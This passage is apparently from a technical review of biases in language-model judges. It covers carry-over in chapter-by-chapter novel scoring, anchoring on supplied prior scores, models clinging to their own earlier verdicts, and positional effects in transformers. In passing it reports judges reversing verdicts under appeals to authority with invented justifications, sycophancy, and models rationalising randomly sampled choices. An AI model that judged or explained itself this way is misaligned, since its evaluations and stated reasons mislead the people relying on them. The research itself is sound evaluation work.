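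General leniency could also look like a lasting good impression. They found that many of the models dwelt on a story's strengths and gave good scores to books that readers disliked. A judge that is lenient about every chapter will stay positive to the end, whatever it wrote at the start. (Leniency doesn't explain why bad opinions persisted.)

The scores for the separate criteria also hint at carry-over. The evidence is weak but worth following up. On plot, the incremental procedure did worse than independent scoring with all six models, and GPT-4o's correlation was 8.0 instead of 14.3. On writing and language, it did better with four of the six. Carry-over could explain this because an author's prose usually stays much the same throughout a book, so an early verdict on it remains roughly right, while a verdict on the plot has to change if the ending fails. But a model also has the most to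 work out about plot at each update, which could explain the difference instead. Goodreads also has no separate ratings for plot or prose, so Yang and Jin compared every criterion with the book's overall rating.

Yang and Jin wanted to find the procedure that best predicts readers' ratings, so they did not reorder chapters, replace openings or alter earlier verdicts. Their comparison is useful for that purpose, and their recommendation to avoid incremental evaluation until models improve significantly is reasonable for the models they tried. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the ranking of the procedures may have changed.

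### What the dataset could still show

For copyright reasons, Yang and Jin release summaries of the books and processed versions of the reviews, but not the novels. A researcher could use the summaries to test whether a false earlier score changes a judge's evaluation of a book. To repeat the chapter-by-chapter evaluation, the researcher would have to buy the books, which the paper lists by title and author.

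A researcher who has the books could delete the previous evaluation from each call and see how the scores change. A simpler analysis needs only the chapter-by-chapter scores from the two procedures. After each chapter, the researcher could compare the incremental judge's running score with the average of the independent scores so far. If a book gets worse and the running score falls more slowly than the average, the judge is giving the opening too much weight. Random errors would instead push the running score away from the average in both directions.

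Yang and Jin sorted readers' comments by topic, including the ending. A researcher could use these comments to choose novels whose readers praised the beginning but complained about the ending, and novels with the opposite pattern. If early impressions persist, the incremental judge should rate the first group higher, and the second group lower, than independent scoring would.

These novels and their reviews may be in a current model's training data, so its ratings could reflect a book's reputation instead of its text. To reduce this problem, Yang and Jin prepared an anonymised test set with names and places replaced, but newer novels would be safer.

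### Later studies that read in sequence

*LitArc-Bench* (2026) has GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro read a literary text one segment at a time and rate each segment before they see the next. The ratings measure emotional response, not quality. Earlier segments and the model's own earlier answers stay in the context. The benchmark compares each rating with the average rating from human readers.

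Unlike LongStoryEval, *LitArc-Bench* has ratings for each segment, which make it possible to check whether a model's errors lean towards its previous answers. It also measures how well models and readers agree on the change from one segment to the next. A model biased towards its earlier answers should change its ratings too little. However, the human readers also went through the text in order, so their average ratings may include some carry-over too.

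*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), which compares several methods of continuing a story, handles the opening differently. Its human raters see the opening but score only the continuation. Each method continues the same eight openings in each of two domains, suspense and humour, so the quality of an opening shouldn't favour one method over another. The study doesn't measure how much the opening influences the scores.

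*LitArc-Bench* has a similar limitation, because all three models follow a single protocol that keeps their earlier answers. Running the same segments again without those answers would show how much they affect later ones.

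## The effect of showing a judge an earlier score

In the carry-over formula, $b$ is how strongly the running score pulls on the next score. The clearest measurements of this kind of pull come from short texts, where researchers attached an earlier score to a text without changing the text.

### How a number changes the next score

A language model writes one token at a time. For each candidate token $d$ it computes a number $z_d$, called a logit, from everything in its context. It then turns the logits into probabilities:

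$$p(d) = \frac{e^{z_d}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When a judge is about to write a score, the ratio of $p(4)$ to $p(5)$ is $e^{z_4 - z_5}$, where $z_4$ and $z_5$ are the logits of the two digits. An earlier score in the context therefore makes a 4 more likely relative to a 5 if it raises $z_4 - z_5$. Suppose the judge would otherwise write 5 with a probability of 80% and 4 with a probability of 20%. If an earlier score of 2 raises $z_4 - z_5$ by 2, the odds of a 4 grow by a factor of 7.4 and its probability becomes 65%. A judge at temperature 0, which always writes the most likely token, now gives a 4. If the difference had grown by only 1, the judge would still have given a 5. At temperature 0, a gradual influence on the logits can therefore cause a sudden drop in the score or leave it unchanged.

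Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured this kind of shift with 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical answers to choose from. They put an irrelevant number before each question, in a sentence about a slot machine. In the control prompts, a string of X's of the same token length replaced the number. Low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it in all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's average answer shifted most, down by 14% of the range of answers after a low number and up by 20% after a high one.

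Owusu and colleagues also traced the effect inside the models. A small share of the internal connections accounted for most of it, and these were nearly the same for low and high numbers. If judges work like these models, a high earlier score should be able to raise a grade through nearly the same connections that allow a low one to lower it.

This pull, called anchoring, is well documented for factual questions. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found it on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed it more consistently than GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's answers were noisier.

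Some newer models seem much less affected by the numbers they are shown. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) showed models numbers 1.5 times too high or too low and said they came from a random-number generator. Jhang's index is 0 if the numbers have no effect on a model's estimates and 1 if the estimates move as far as the numbers do, on a logarithmic scale. It was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, but small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers in a preliminary set that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for it. Its low index may not carry over to judging a new report, because a model can't recall how good that report is.

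### Random earlier scores on unchanged texts

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models grade 20 texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. GPT-5.2 wrote five texts for each of four tasks (summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions), with instructions to make them competent but not exceptional.

Each judge graded each text under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. The second added a label calling the text a revision. The third added the label, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which was a random number from 0 to just under 4 but was presented as genuine. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature (four settings). They attempted 192,000 evaluations in total and got 185,271 usable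 scores.

The table shows how the results changed from the first condition to the third:

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | -0.706 | -1.139 to -0.245 | -22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | -0.411 | -0.457 to -0.361 | -14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.269 | -0.326 to -0.221 | -4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.254 | -0.298 to -0.208 | -3.1 |
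| Qwen2.5-7B | -0.233 | -0.324 to -0.150 | -8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -0.072 | -0.130 to -0.001 | -5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.025 | -0.050 to -0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.009 | -0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

The texts were the same in both conditions, so an independent judge's scores would not have changed. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The two increases in pass rate could be due to chance. A small shift can still matter near a pass mark. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07 on average, but its pass rate fell by almost 6 percentage points.

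The intervals reflect how much the results depend on the choice of texts. There are only 20 texts, so the evidence is weaker than 192,000 calls might suggest. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot from text to text. Scores fell by an average of 0.05 for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three tasks. Perhaps code gives a judge firmer evidence, such as a specific bug, but the study doesn't test this.

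Scores close to 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could exaggerate the effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at the 60 combinations of model and text whose scores averaged between 3 and 4.5 in the first condition. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was -0.23, so the ceiling at 5 can't fully explain the effect.

### Two gaps in the design

Every prior score was below the pass mark, because the study is modeled on a workflow in which writers revise only the texts that fail. The results therefore show that a low earlier score can lower a grade, but the study didn't test whether a high earlier score raises it, which is the main concern when a report opens well.

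The third condition, the full metadata block, also adds more than the prior score. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full block. The final drop of 0.44 could come from the prior score, but a judge might also mark a text down for being a fourth attempt. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a control prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score.

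An incremental judge's earlier score is its own, covers other sections and usually comes with a critique, whereas the judges in this experiment saw a bare number, apparently from an earlier evaluation of the same piece. That number is arguably better evidence about the current text than the first factory's score is about the third factory, so an incremental judge might rely on its earlier score less. But it also has instructions to update that score, which could make it rely on the score more. The experiment covers only one step, while judging a book might take 40.

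### Whether the value of the earlier score matters

If a new score moves towards an earlier one, an earlier score of 1 should lower the grade more than an earlier score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on the same piece of creative writing, which they picked because the effect on it was strong. They made 100 calls with each of four earlier scores (1, 2, 3 and 3.9).

Without metadata, the model gave the digit 5 a probability of 93% and the digit 4 a probability of 7%. With metadata, it gave the digit 4 practically 100%, whichever prior score the prompt contained. The researchers call this a threshold-like response because adding the metadata changed the score a lot, while changing the prior score in it had almost no effect.

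The evidence for a threshold is weak. Once the digit 4 has all the probability, a lower earlier score can't make it any more likely, and a stronger effect would show up in the digits only if it were strong enough to produce a 3. Llama-3.2-3B partly repeated the pattern on the text used to test it. The metadata hardly affected the two larger Llama models, so their results can't show whether its value matters.

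The study's results for a second text, a summary, look more like a proportional pull. There, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each extra point of prior score. In the carry-over formula, with the prior score in place of the running score, that slope is $b$. The summary scored 4.245 without metadata, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475, so the formula predicts a change of

$$0.267 \times (2.475 - 4.245) \approx -0.47$$

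The actual change was -0.43. On this text, then, GPT-4.1 moved about a quarter of the way towards the number it saw.

If a judge responds proportionally to an earlier score, replacing a false 4 with a false 9 should change the scores of later sections. If the response is threshold-like, the same replacement might change nothing, even though the presence of a score was distorting every grade. An experimenter who swaps false scores should therefore also run the judge with no earlier score.

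### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had already classified the messages and got about half right.

GPT-4.1 made a fresh decision on each of the 222 messages it had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of the errors with no metadata and 23.0% with the revision label. When the prompt also included the old wrong label, it corrected only 11.3%, which is 48% fewer than with no metadata. The revision label alone did not reduce corrections, so the old label is the most likely cause of the drop, although the attempt number changed too.

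The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the older model got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the attached label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without metadata. Some answers might have changed on a second run anyway, so the fall in accuracy is the safer measure of harm.

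The first group is a fair analogy for a document judge that formed a mistaken view early and later has the evidence to correct it. The analogy is loose because GPT-4.1 saw the same message that the old label described, whereas a document judge gets new sections and may no longer have the old ones.

### Reasoning first, or ignoring the score

Two cheap remedies are to make the judge reason before it scores and to tell it to ignore the metadata. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1 on the summary:

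| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Slope per point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | -0.429 | 0.267 |
| Reasoning first | 4.458 | 3.825 | -0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | -0.457 | -0.007 |

Step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) made the effect about 48% larger, nearly doubled the slope, and used 18% more tokens. With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer mattered, but the judge still lowered its scores by about as much as it had without the warning. A researcher who looked only at the slope would conclude that the warning had worked.

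The warning worked better than reasoning on the marketing messages. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was right 74.4% of the time whether or not the prompt included a wrong label, and only 4.3% of its correct answers switched to that label. With reasoning, a wrong label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and 13.4% of correct answers switched. Reasoning also lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.0% when there was no metadata.

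These tests cover one model, one summary and one set of messages, so they don't show which remedy works best in general. GPT-4.1 is also an older model that doesn't reason unless prompted, and a current reasoning model might respond differently. The warning makes little sense for an incremental judge, which can't update a running score and disregard it at the same time. It would suit a judge that scores each section separately while old scores remain in the conversation, though leaving those scores out would be simpler.

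### When the earlier verdict is favourable

Three other studies included favourable verdicts, which the random-score experiment left out. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three models that return a score or a choice without writing any text. The models rated the humour of edited headlines, the helpfulness of replies and the relevance of summaries, with 1,500 items for each. Each item came with a note that a previous automated evaluator had rated it either near the top or near the bottom of the scale.

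The favourable note produced higher scores than the unfavourable one in all nine combinations of model and quality. These are the differences in points, with every scale converted to 0 to 100:

| Model | Humour | Helpfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.5 | 11.8 | 5.2 |
| Clef Flash | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity Decider | 19.1 | 9.3 | 10.3 |

The favourable and unfavourable notes had the same format, so the difference in scores must come from the verdict, not from the presence of extra metadata. But that difference doesn't show how much praise raised scores and how much criticism lowered them. The notes also contained no number, and they described the item under evaluation, not an earlier section.

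Perplexity Decider had the largest gap in two of the three columns, yet it gave nearly identical scores when Agrawal and Mamidi repeated an unchanged request. Getting the same answer from a judge on repeated runs is therefore no evidence that it is unaffected by earlier scores.

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a supplied score can raise a grade. Preiss and Yang had models review 98 health research publications on a scale of 1 to 4, in some cases from the full text. When given the human experts' score, Llama-3.1-8B raised its own score to match in 31 of the 68 reviews that had been too low, and lowered it to match in 38 of the 82 that had been too high. Some of these scores might have changed on a second reading anyway. More importantly, the supplied score was correct and served as guidance, so following it was a sensible use of evidence.

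Preiss and Yang also supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, whether or not it was right. The final score matched the supplied one 31.89% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from a judge that ignored the supplied score and always gave a publication the same score. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, so the models followed the supplied score to some extent but were far from copying it.

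The written reviews also changed. When a low score rose to the experts' level, the review usually gave more space to strengths and less to weaknesses. When a high score fell, the review used less language about novelty and world-leading work. This matters for incremental evaluation because the critique passes to the next step along with the score. If the score for section two has already shaped the critique, deleting that score before section three won't remove all of its influence.

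In both of these studies, the earlier verdict was about the text being evaluated. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a document with several sections, because the judge graded an answer after seeing a different answer to the same question, with a score from 1 to 5 attached. When the attached score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give similar scores.

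A reference answer with a score of 5 didn't produce the same pull, and it led to some of the closest agreement with human graders. The judges may have used the excellent answer as a standard for the other one. A brilliant first section could likewise make a judge stricter with the rest, which would be a negative $b$. However, the quality of the reference answer changed along with its score, so the study can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text. A judge is also more likely to compare two answers to one question than two chapters of a report.

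### Several scores in one reply

A judge can also be influenced by scores it has just written in the same reply. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 grade news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

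The contrast is striking, but it doesn't prove that the first score caused the second. GPT-4 may have formed one general impression of each summary and expressed it twice, as human essay graders do when they show the halo effect. The experts also gave nearly every summary a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. A better comparison would use scores that GPT-4 gave in separate replies.

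Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with GPT-3.5. The Kendall correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The decline is small and uneven, but it suggests that earlier scores interfere with later ones. The researchers recommend asking for only one quality per reply.

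Both models are now very old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. But the arrangement still matters for long documents, because Yang and Jin's incremental judge also wrote several scores at every chapter. A harsh score for plot could lower the score for characters in the same reply, and the next chapter's evaluation would then start from both scores.

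## The effect of a judge's own earlier verdicts

In most of the experiments above, the earlier score came from outside the judge. An incremental judge sees its own earlier verdicts, which could influence it in two ways. It could continue a pattern, giving the seventh section a low mark because it gave the first six low marks. It could also stick to an earlier verdict, so that a judge that called a report excellent after section one may keep calling it excellent even when the later sections are poor.

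In the running-score formulas, continuing a pattern acts like the pull $b$, because it changes the next section's score. Defending an answer acts like a step $w_k$ that is too small, because it keeps the running score from moving as far as it should.

### A run of yes or no verdicts

Temkit's AMEL study looked for the first effect. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes/no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Over 84,088 calls, they judged 63 items, each on its own and at the end of a conversation that contained verdicts on 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items. These earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit wrote them in advance, and they were correct, so the models were not reacting to their own mistakes.

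Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points, a small effect in standardised terms (d = -0.17, 95% interval from -0.21 to -0.13). The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history.

The effect was larger on items that a model was unsure about. For items that a model always answered the same way without a history, d was -0.15, compared with -0.36 for the items with the least consistent answers. Earlier verdicts might therefore affect a judge of documents most on middling sections, where the score is hardest to check.

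Five earlier verdicts, the fewest the study tested, shifted the answers about as much as fifty did. If the same holds for documents, a judge would be about as biased at chapter 6 as at chapter 40.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because Temkit's program could not find a yes or no in 7.09% of the replies. Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers. Depending on how the unreadable replies are counted, d could range from about -0.03, if all of them went against the effect, to -0.32, if all of them supported it. Both extremes are unlikely, and leaving out Opus 4.6 did not change the result.

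### Which way the verdicts moved

The direction of the effect is a bigger problem. Temkit's bias score is the change in the probability of "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history, but the change in the probability of "yes" after a mostly positive one.

| Earlier verdicts | Average bias score | Meaning under the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | -0.113 | "No" became 11.3 points less likely |
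| Balanced | -0.101 | "No" became 10.1 points less likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became 5.3 points more likely |

According to Temkit's summary, the models moved towards the prevailing verdict, negative histories had a stronger effect than positive ones, and the models also drifted towards "no" in general. However, the formula implies a general drift towards "yes", which was strongest after a mostly negative history.

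Other results in the paper fit the formula better than they fit the summary. In five examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a forum comment in all ten trials without a history, then approved it in all ten after a mostly negative one. On the code questions, its average probability of "yes" was 13% without a history and higher after both negative and positive ones. Llama 3.2 3B's average also rose after both, from 14%. If the formula is right, a history made "no" about 9 points less likely on average. The published average is only 5 points because the positive histories enter it with the opposite sign.

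On the summary's reading, a run of harsh verdicts makes a document judge's next verdict harsher, whereas on the formula's reading it makes the next one more lenient, perhaps because mediocre code looks better after a series of terrible examples. Temkit's regression suggests the more lenient pattern on borderline items, where approvals rose by about 21 points after mostly negative histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly positive ones. That pattern would correspond to a negative $b$ in the carry-over formula.

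When compared item by item, the shift after a negative history was 1.52 times as large as the shift after a positive one. But a balanced history had nearly the same effect as a mostly negative one (-0.101 versus -0.113). Both scores measure the probability of "no", so this comparison holds whichever reading is right. So most of the shift after a negative history doesn't come from its being negative.

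The shift may come from seeing any verdicts at all. A model given only the question "Is this code production-ready?" isn't told how strict to be, and a few correct verdicts show the standard. In a control experiment with two models, Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers. The bias score on the code items shrank from -0.30 to -0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from -0.45 to -0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the length of the conversation explains only part of the shift. Some of the rest could be a legitimate adjustment to the standard.

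### Position and balance

Temkit also tested whether the position of the earlier verdicts matters by placing five mostly negative turns at the start, at the end or at intervals in an otherwise balanced 50-turn conversation. The bias scores were -0.36, -0.39 and -0.38, and Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. But the same two models averaged about -0.38 on the same items after 50 balanced turns alone. The five turns had almost no effect in any position, so the test can't show whether their position matters.

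For evaluators who can't use a fresh context for each item, Temkit recommends mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no". In a test of this advice, three models judged all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, with their own earlier replies left in the history. When the items ran from good to borderline to bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%. There was no such trend when good and bad items alternated.

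This is weak support for mixing. The share reached 100% just where the clearly bad items began, so a judge that ignored its history would have produced much the same rise, as Temkit acknowledges. The mixed order also moved the verdicts further from those in fresh contexts, with an average bias score of -0.116, against -0.015 for the sorted order. A balanced history may prevent long runs of one verdict, but it does not make the verdicts independent. A balanced history is also hard to arrange for a book, since the author decides where the weak chapters go.

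### Defending an answer already given

The second effect needs a different experiment, in which a model answers a question and then gets a chance to change its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, that agreed, disagreed or gave no visible answer. (The other model was fictitious.)

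Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid that answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a model that can't see its first answer has to answer again from scratch, and its answers vary by chance. The change in Gemma's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, is better evidence that seeing the first answer affects the model. With no advice, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer barely changed when the answer was hidden but rose by about 21 percentage points when it was visible, even though the model had received no new information about the city.

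Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option once one has chosen it. They tested three explanations:

- **Copying.** If the model simply repeated whatever answer it saw, it would also repeat a wrong one. On an easy task (finding the even number out of two), the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong number. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers.
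- **Preferring the context to memory.** A visible answer might win because the model has to recall the latitude from training. The researchers invented cities and put all 400 latitudes in the prompt. The gap remained, with 33.2% of answers changing when hidden and 17.2% when visible.
- **Ownership.** The researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The gap disappeared, with 31.3% of answers changing when hidden and 33.2% when visible.

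The test with invented cities is the most relevant to a judge that keeps the whole document in its context. It suggests that a model's earlier answer can influence its later ones even when the model has access to the evidence.

The ownership test suggests an easy remedy: present the previous evaluation as another judge's work. However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could also have led the model to disregard the answer. And in the random-score experiment, bare numbers that the judges had not written still lowered their grades. A new label might make a judge less likely to keep an old verdict without removing the anchoring.

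A model can also stick with an answer that it reached by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) let random sampling determine a model's choice and left that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported it. An incremental judge might similarly give a first score that is slightly off by chance, write a critique that justifies it, and carry both into later sections.

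### Overreacting to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues also found the opposite problem, which is that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option. By the rules of probability, its confidence should become

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If a model is 70% confident in its answer and receives opposing advice that is 70% accurate, its confidence should fall to 50%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice lowered its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with Gemma had 1.1 times the correct effect. So Gemma did not show confirmation bias, which would have led it to favour advice that agreed with it.

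Gemma switched answers even when the advice was no better than chance. With an adviser that was 50% accurate on a two-way question, and with the first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched if its confidence had been below 77%. Above that level it usually kept its answer, and the change between the two was abrupt.

When the first answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out. In the 70% example, contrary advice lowers confidence by about 40 points, twice the correct 20, while seeing the answer adds back 21, leaving confidence at about 51%. This calculation uses average effects, so it is only a rough illustration. Across all the cases with contrary advice, Gemma's confidence ended about 9 points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden.

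Models differ in how much a visible earlier answer makes them resist contrary advice. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but after contrary advice it changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones. With contrary advice, o1-preview changed 36.2% of visible answers and 81.8% of hidden ones. All of these models are old, so the existence of both tendencies, keeping a visible answer and changing it after contrary advice, is more informative than their exact size.

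### A weak chapter after a strong opening

What would the two tendencies do to a running score? Suppose a judge gives a novel 8 out of 10 after four chapters. If all chapters count equally, the fifth should move the score a fifth of the way towards its own score. Suppose the judge doubles that movement because it overreacts to contrary evidence, then takes back half a point because it is attached to the 8. (Both numbers are hypothetical.)

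| Score the fifth chapter deserves | Correct fall | Fall with both tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The judge's score doesn't change after a slightly weaker chapter and changes too much after a terrible one. Over a whole book, a gradual decline could barely change the opening score, while a single disastrous chapter could lower it too much. A strong chapter after a weak opening should produce the same pattern in reverse, because Kumaran and colleagues measured disagreement with the model, not criticism.

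A researcher could test this prediction with two versions of a document whose sections have the same average quality. One version would decline slowly in quality after the opening, while the other would stay high in quality except for one very bad section.

The prediction assumes that a judge reacts to a weak chapter as it would to contrary advice, and it may not. The advice said outright that the model's answer was wrong. A bad fifth chapter contains no such challenge, and it doesn't imply that the judge overrated the first four. If weak chapters don't provoke an overreaction, only the judge's attachment to its opening verdict remains, so that verdict persists. This would fit Yang and Jin's remark that early opinions tended to last.

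The wording of the prompt could affect whether a judge keeps or reverses its earlier verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), LLM judges that were challenged after deciding often reversed their verdicts, especially when the challenge appealed to authority. Their new justifications frequently had little in common with the old ones, which suggests that the judges were finding reasons for the reversal rather than correcting an error. An evaluator who asks a judge to "reconsider" its score after each chapter might get similar reversals.

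Models can largely avoid both errors. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information over several turns, some of which changed the correct answer. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B kept their first answer in 43% and 48% of the conversations where it should have changed, while Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5-mini did so in 5% or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wasn't just changing its answers more readily, since it wrongly changed them on fewer than 1% of irrelevant turns, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator can therefore reduce both errors a lot by choosing the right model, though *DERELAB* tested logic problems rather than ratings.

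### Persistence over several rounds

Kumaran and colleagues gave their models one chance to revise a verdict, but a model judging a book revises its verdict many times. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models debate who was to blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. Each debate continued until the models agreed, for up to four rounds, and the models could see each other's verdicts and explanations from earlier rounds.

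Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated each model's inertia, meaning how much higher its odds of giving a verdict were if it had given the same one in the previous round. After accounting for the model's general preferences and the dispute itself, the odds were 8.31 times as high for GPT-4.1, 4.39 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.76 times for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A verdict that would otherwise have had a 50% chance would therefore have an 89%, 81% or 73% chance, respectively.

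GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 of the 1,000 disputes, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of their debates. When the models took turns instead, and GPT-4.1 saw another verdict before giving its own, it usually agreed. It seems to have been much easier to influence before it had given a verdict than afterwards.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the earlier verdict. If GPT-4.1 read a dispute the same way each time, it would repeat its verdict even without seeing the earlier one, and the statistical model would count the repetition as inertia. The study has no condition that hides the earlier verdict. The models also judged the same dispute each time, so a consistent answer was often reasonable, whereas a model judging a long document gets new material at every step.

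### Persistence inside the model

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a conversation's history in a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing a reply. They studied factual errors, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) in conversations with three openly available models.

One study measured the persistence of a behaviour by adding the probability that it recurs after a turn that had it to the probability that it stays absent after a turn that didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous turn has no effect. For refusals on one set of questions, the sum was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, and the average over all the behaviours was 1.31. The most recent turn had the most influence.

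However, the researchers had put similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar requests in a row without any influence from its history. Shuffling the questions lowered the average to 1.06. In a better test, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after different preceding turns, and the sums ranged from 1.03 to 1.20. History still had an effect, but a much smaller one than the main figure suggests.

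Simhi and colleagues separately averaged the models' internal states with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle tended to be wider for more persistent behaviours, with a correlation of 0.78. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its internal state rotated only 77% of the way on average, as though it kept some trace of the previous turn. They call this a "geometric trap".

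The evidence doesn't fully support the name, because the experiments didn't alter the internal states to see whether the behaviour changed. The wide angle may therefore accompany persistence without causing it. The experiments also didn't cover ratings, and a favourable opinion of a report may not have as distinct an internal state as a refusal. But persistence was strongest when a conversation stayed on one topic, as the evaluation of a single document normally does.

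### Asking for a verdict halfway

None of these studies had a model rate successive parts of one document. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read short versions of six real criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either only at the end or also halfway through.

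This design isolates the effect of giving an early verdict, because the evidence and its order are the same whether or not the model gives one. Giving a halfway rating changed GPT-4o's final ratings, but not in the same way as it changed people's. The order of the evidence also had a clear effect. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects, and prompts that asked for legal expertise, careful deliberation or an explicit justification did not reliably remove them.

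The same comparison would work for a long report. One judge would give a running score after every section, and another would score the report only at the end. Like deleting the earlier judgements, this test would keep the text in its original order.

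## How early text survives in the context or the summary

The opening of a document may affect later scores through its content, even when the context contains no earlier scores or critiques. A judge that reads the full transcript may give the opening more or less weight than the text that follows. If the judge works from a running summary instead, several rounds of rewriting may remove much of the opening.

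### Why a model can favour both ends of its input

Nearly all LLMs are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Most LLMs use causal masking, so each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's list.

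In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) assumes that before a model is trained, each token splits its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. In a four-token input, token 1 draws only on itself, token 2 on two tokens, token 3 on three and token 4 on all four. After one layer, token 4 therefore contains an equal share of each.

In the second layer, token 4 averages the four tokens again, but most of them are now mixtures. Token 1 still contains only itself, while token 2 is half token 1, token 3 is a third token 1 and token 4 is a quarter token 1. The share of token 1 in token 4 becomes

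$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{25}{48}\approx 52\%$$

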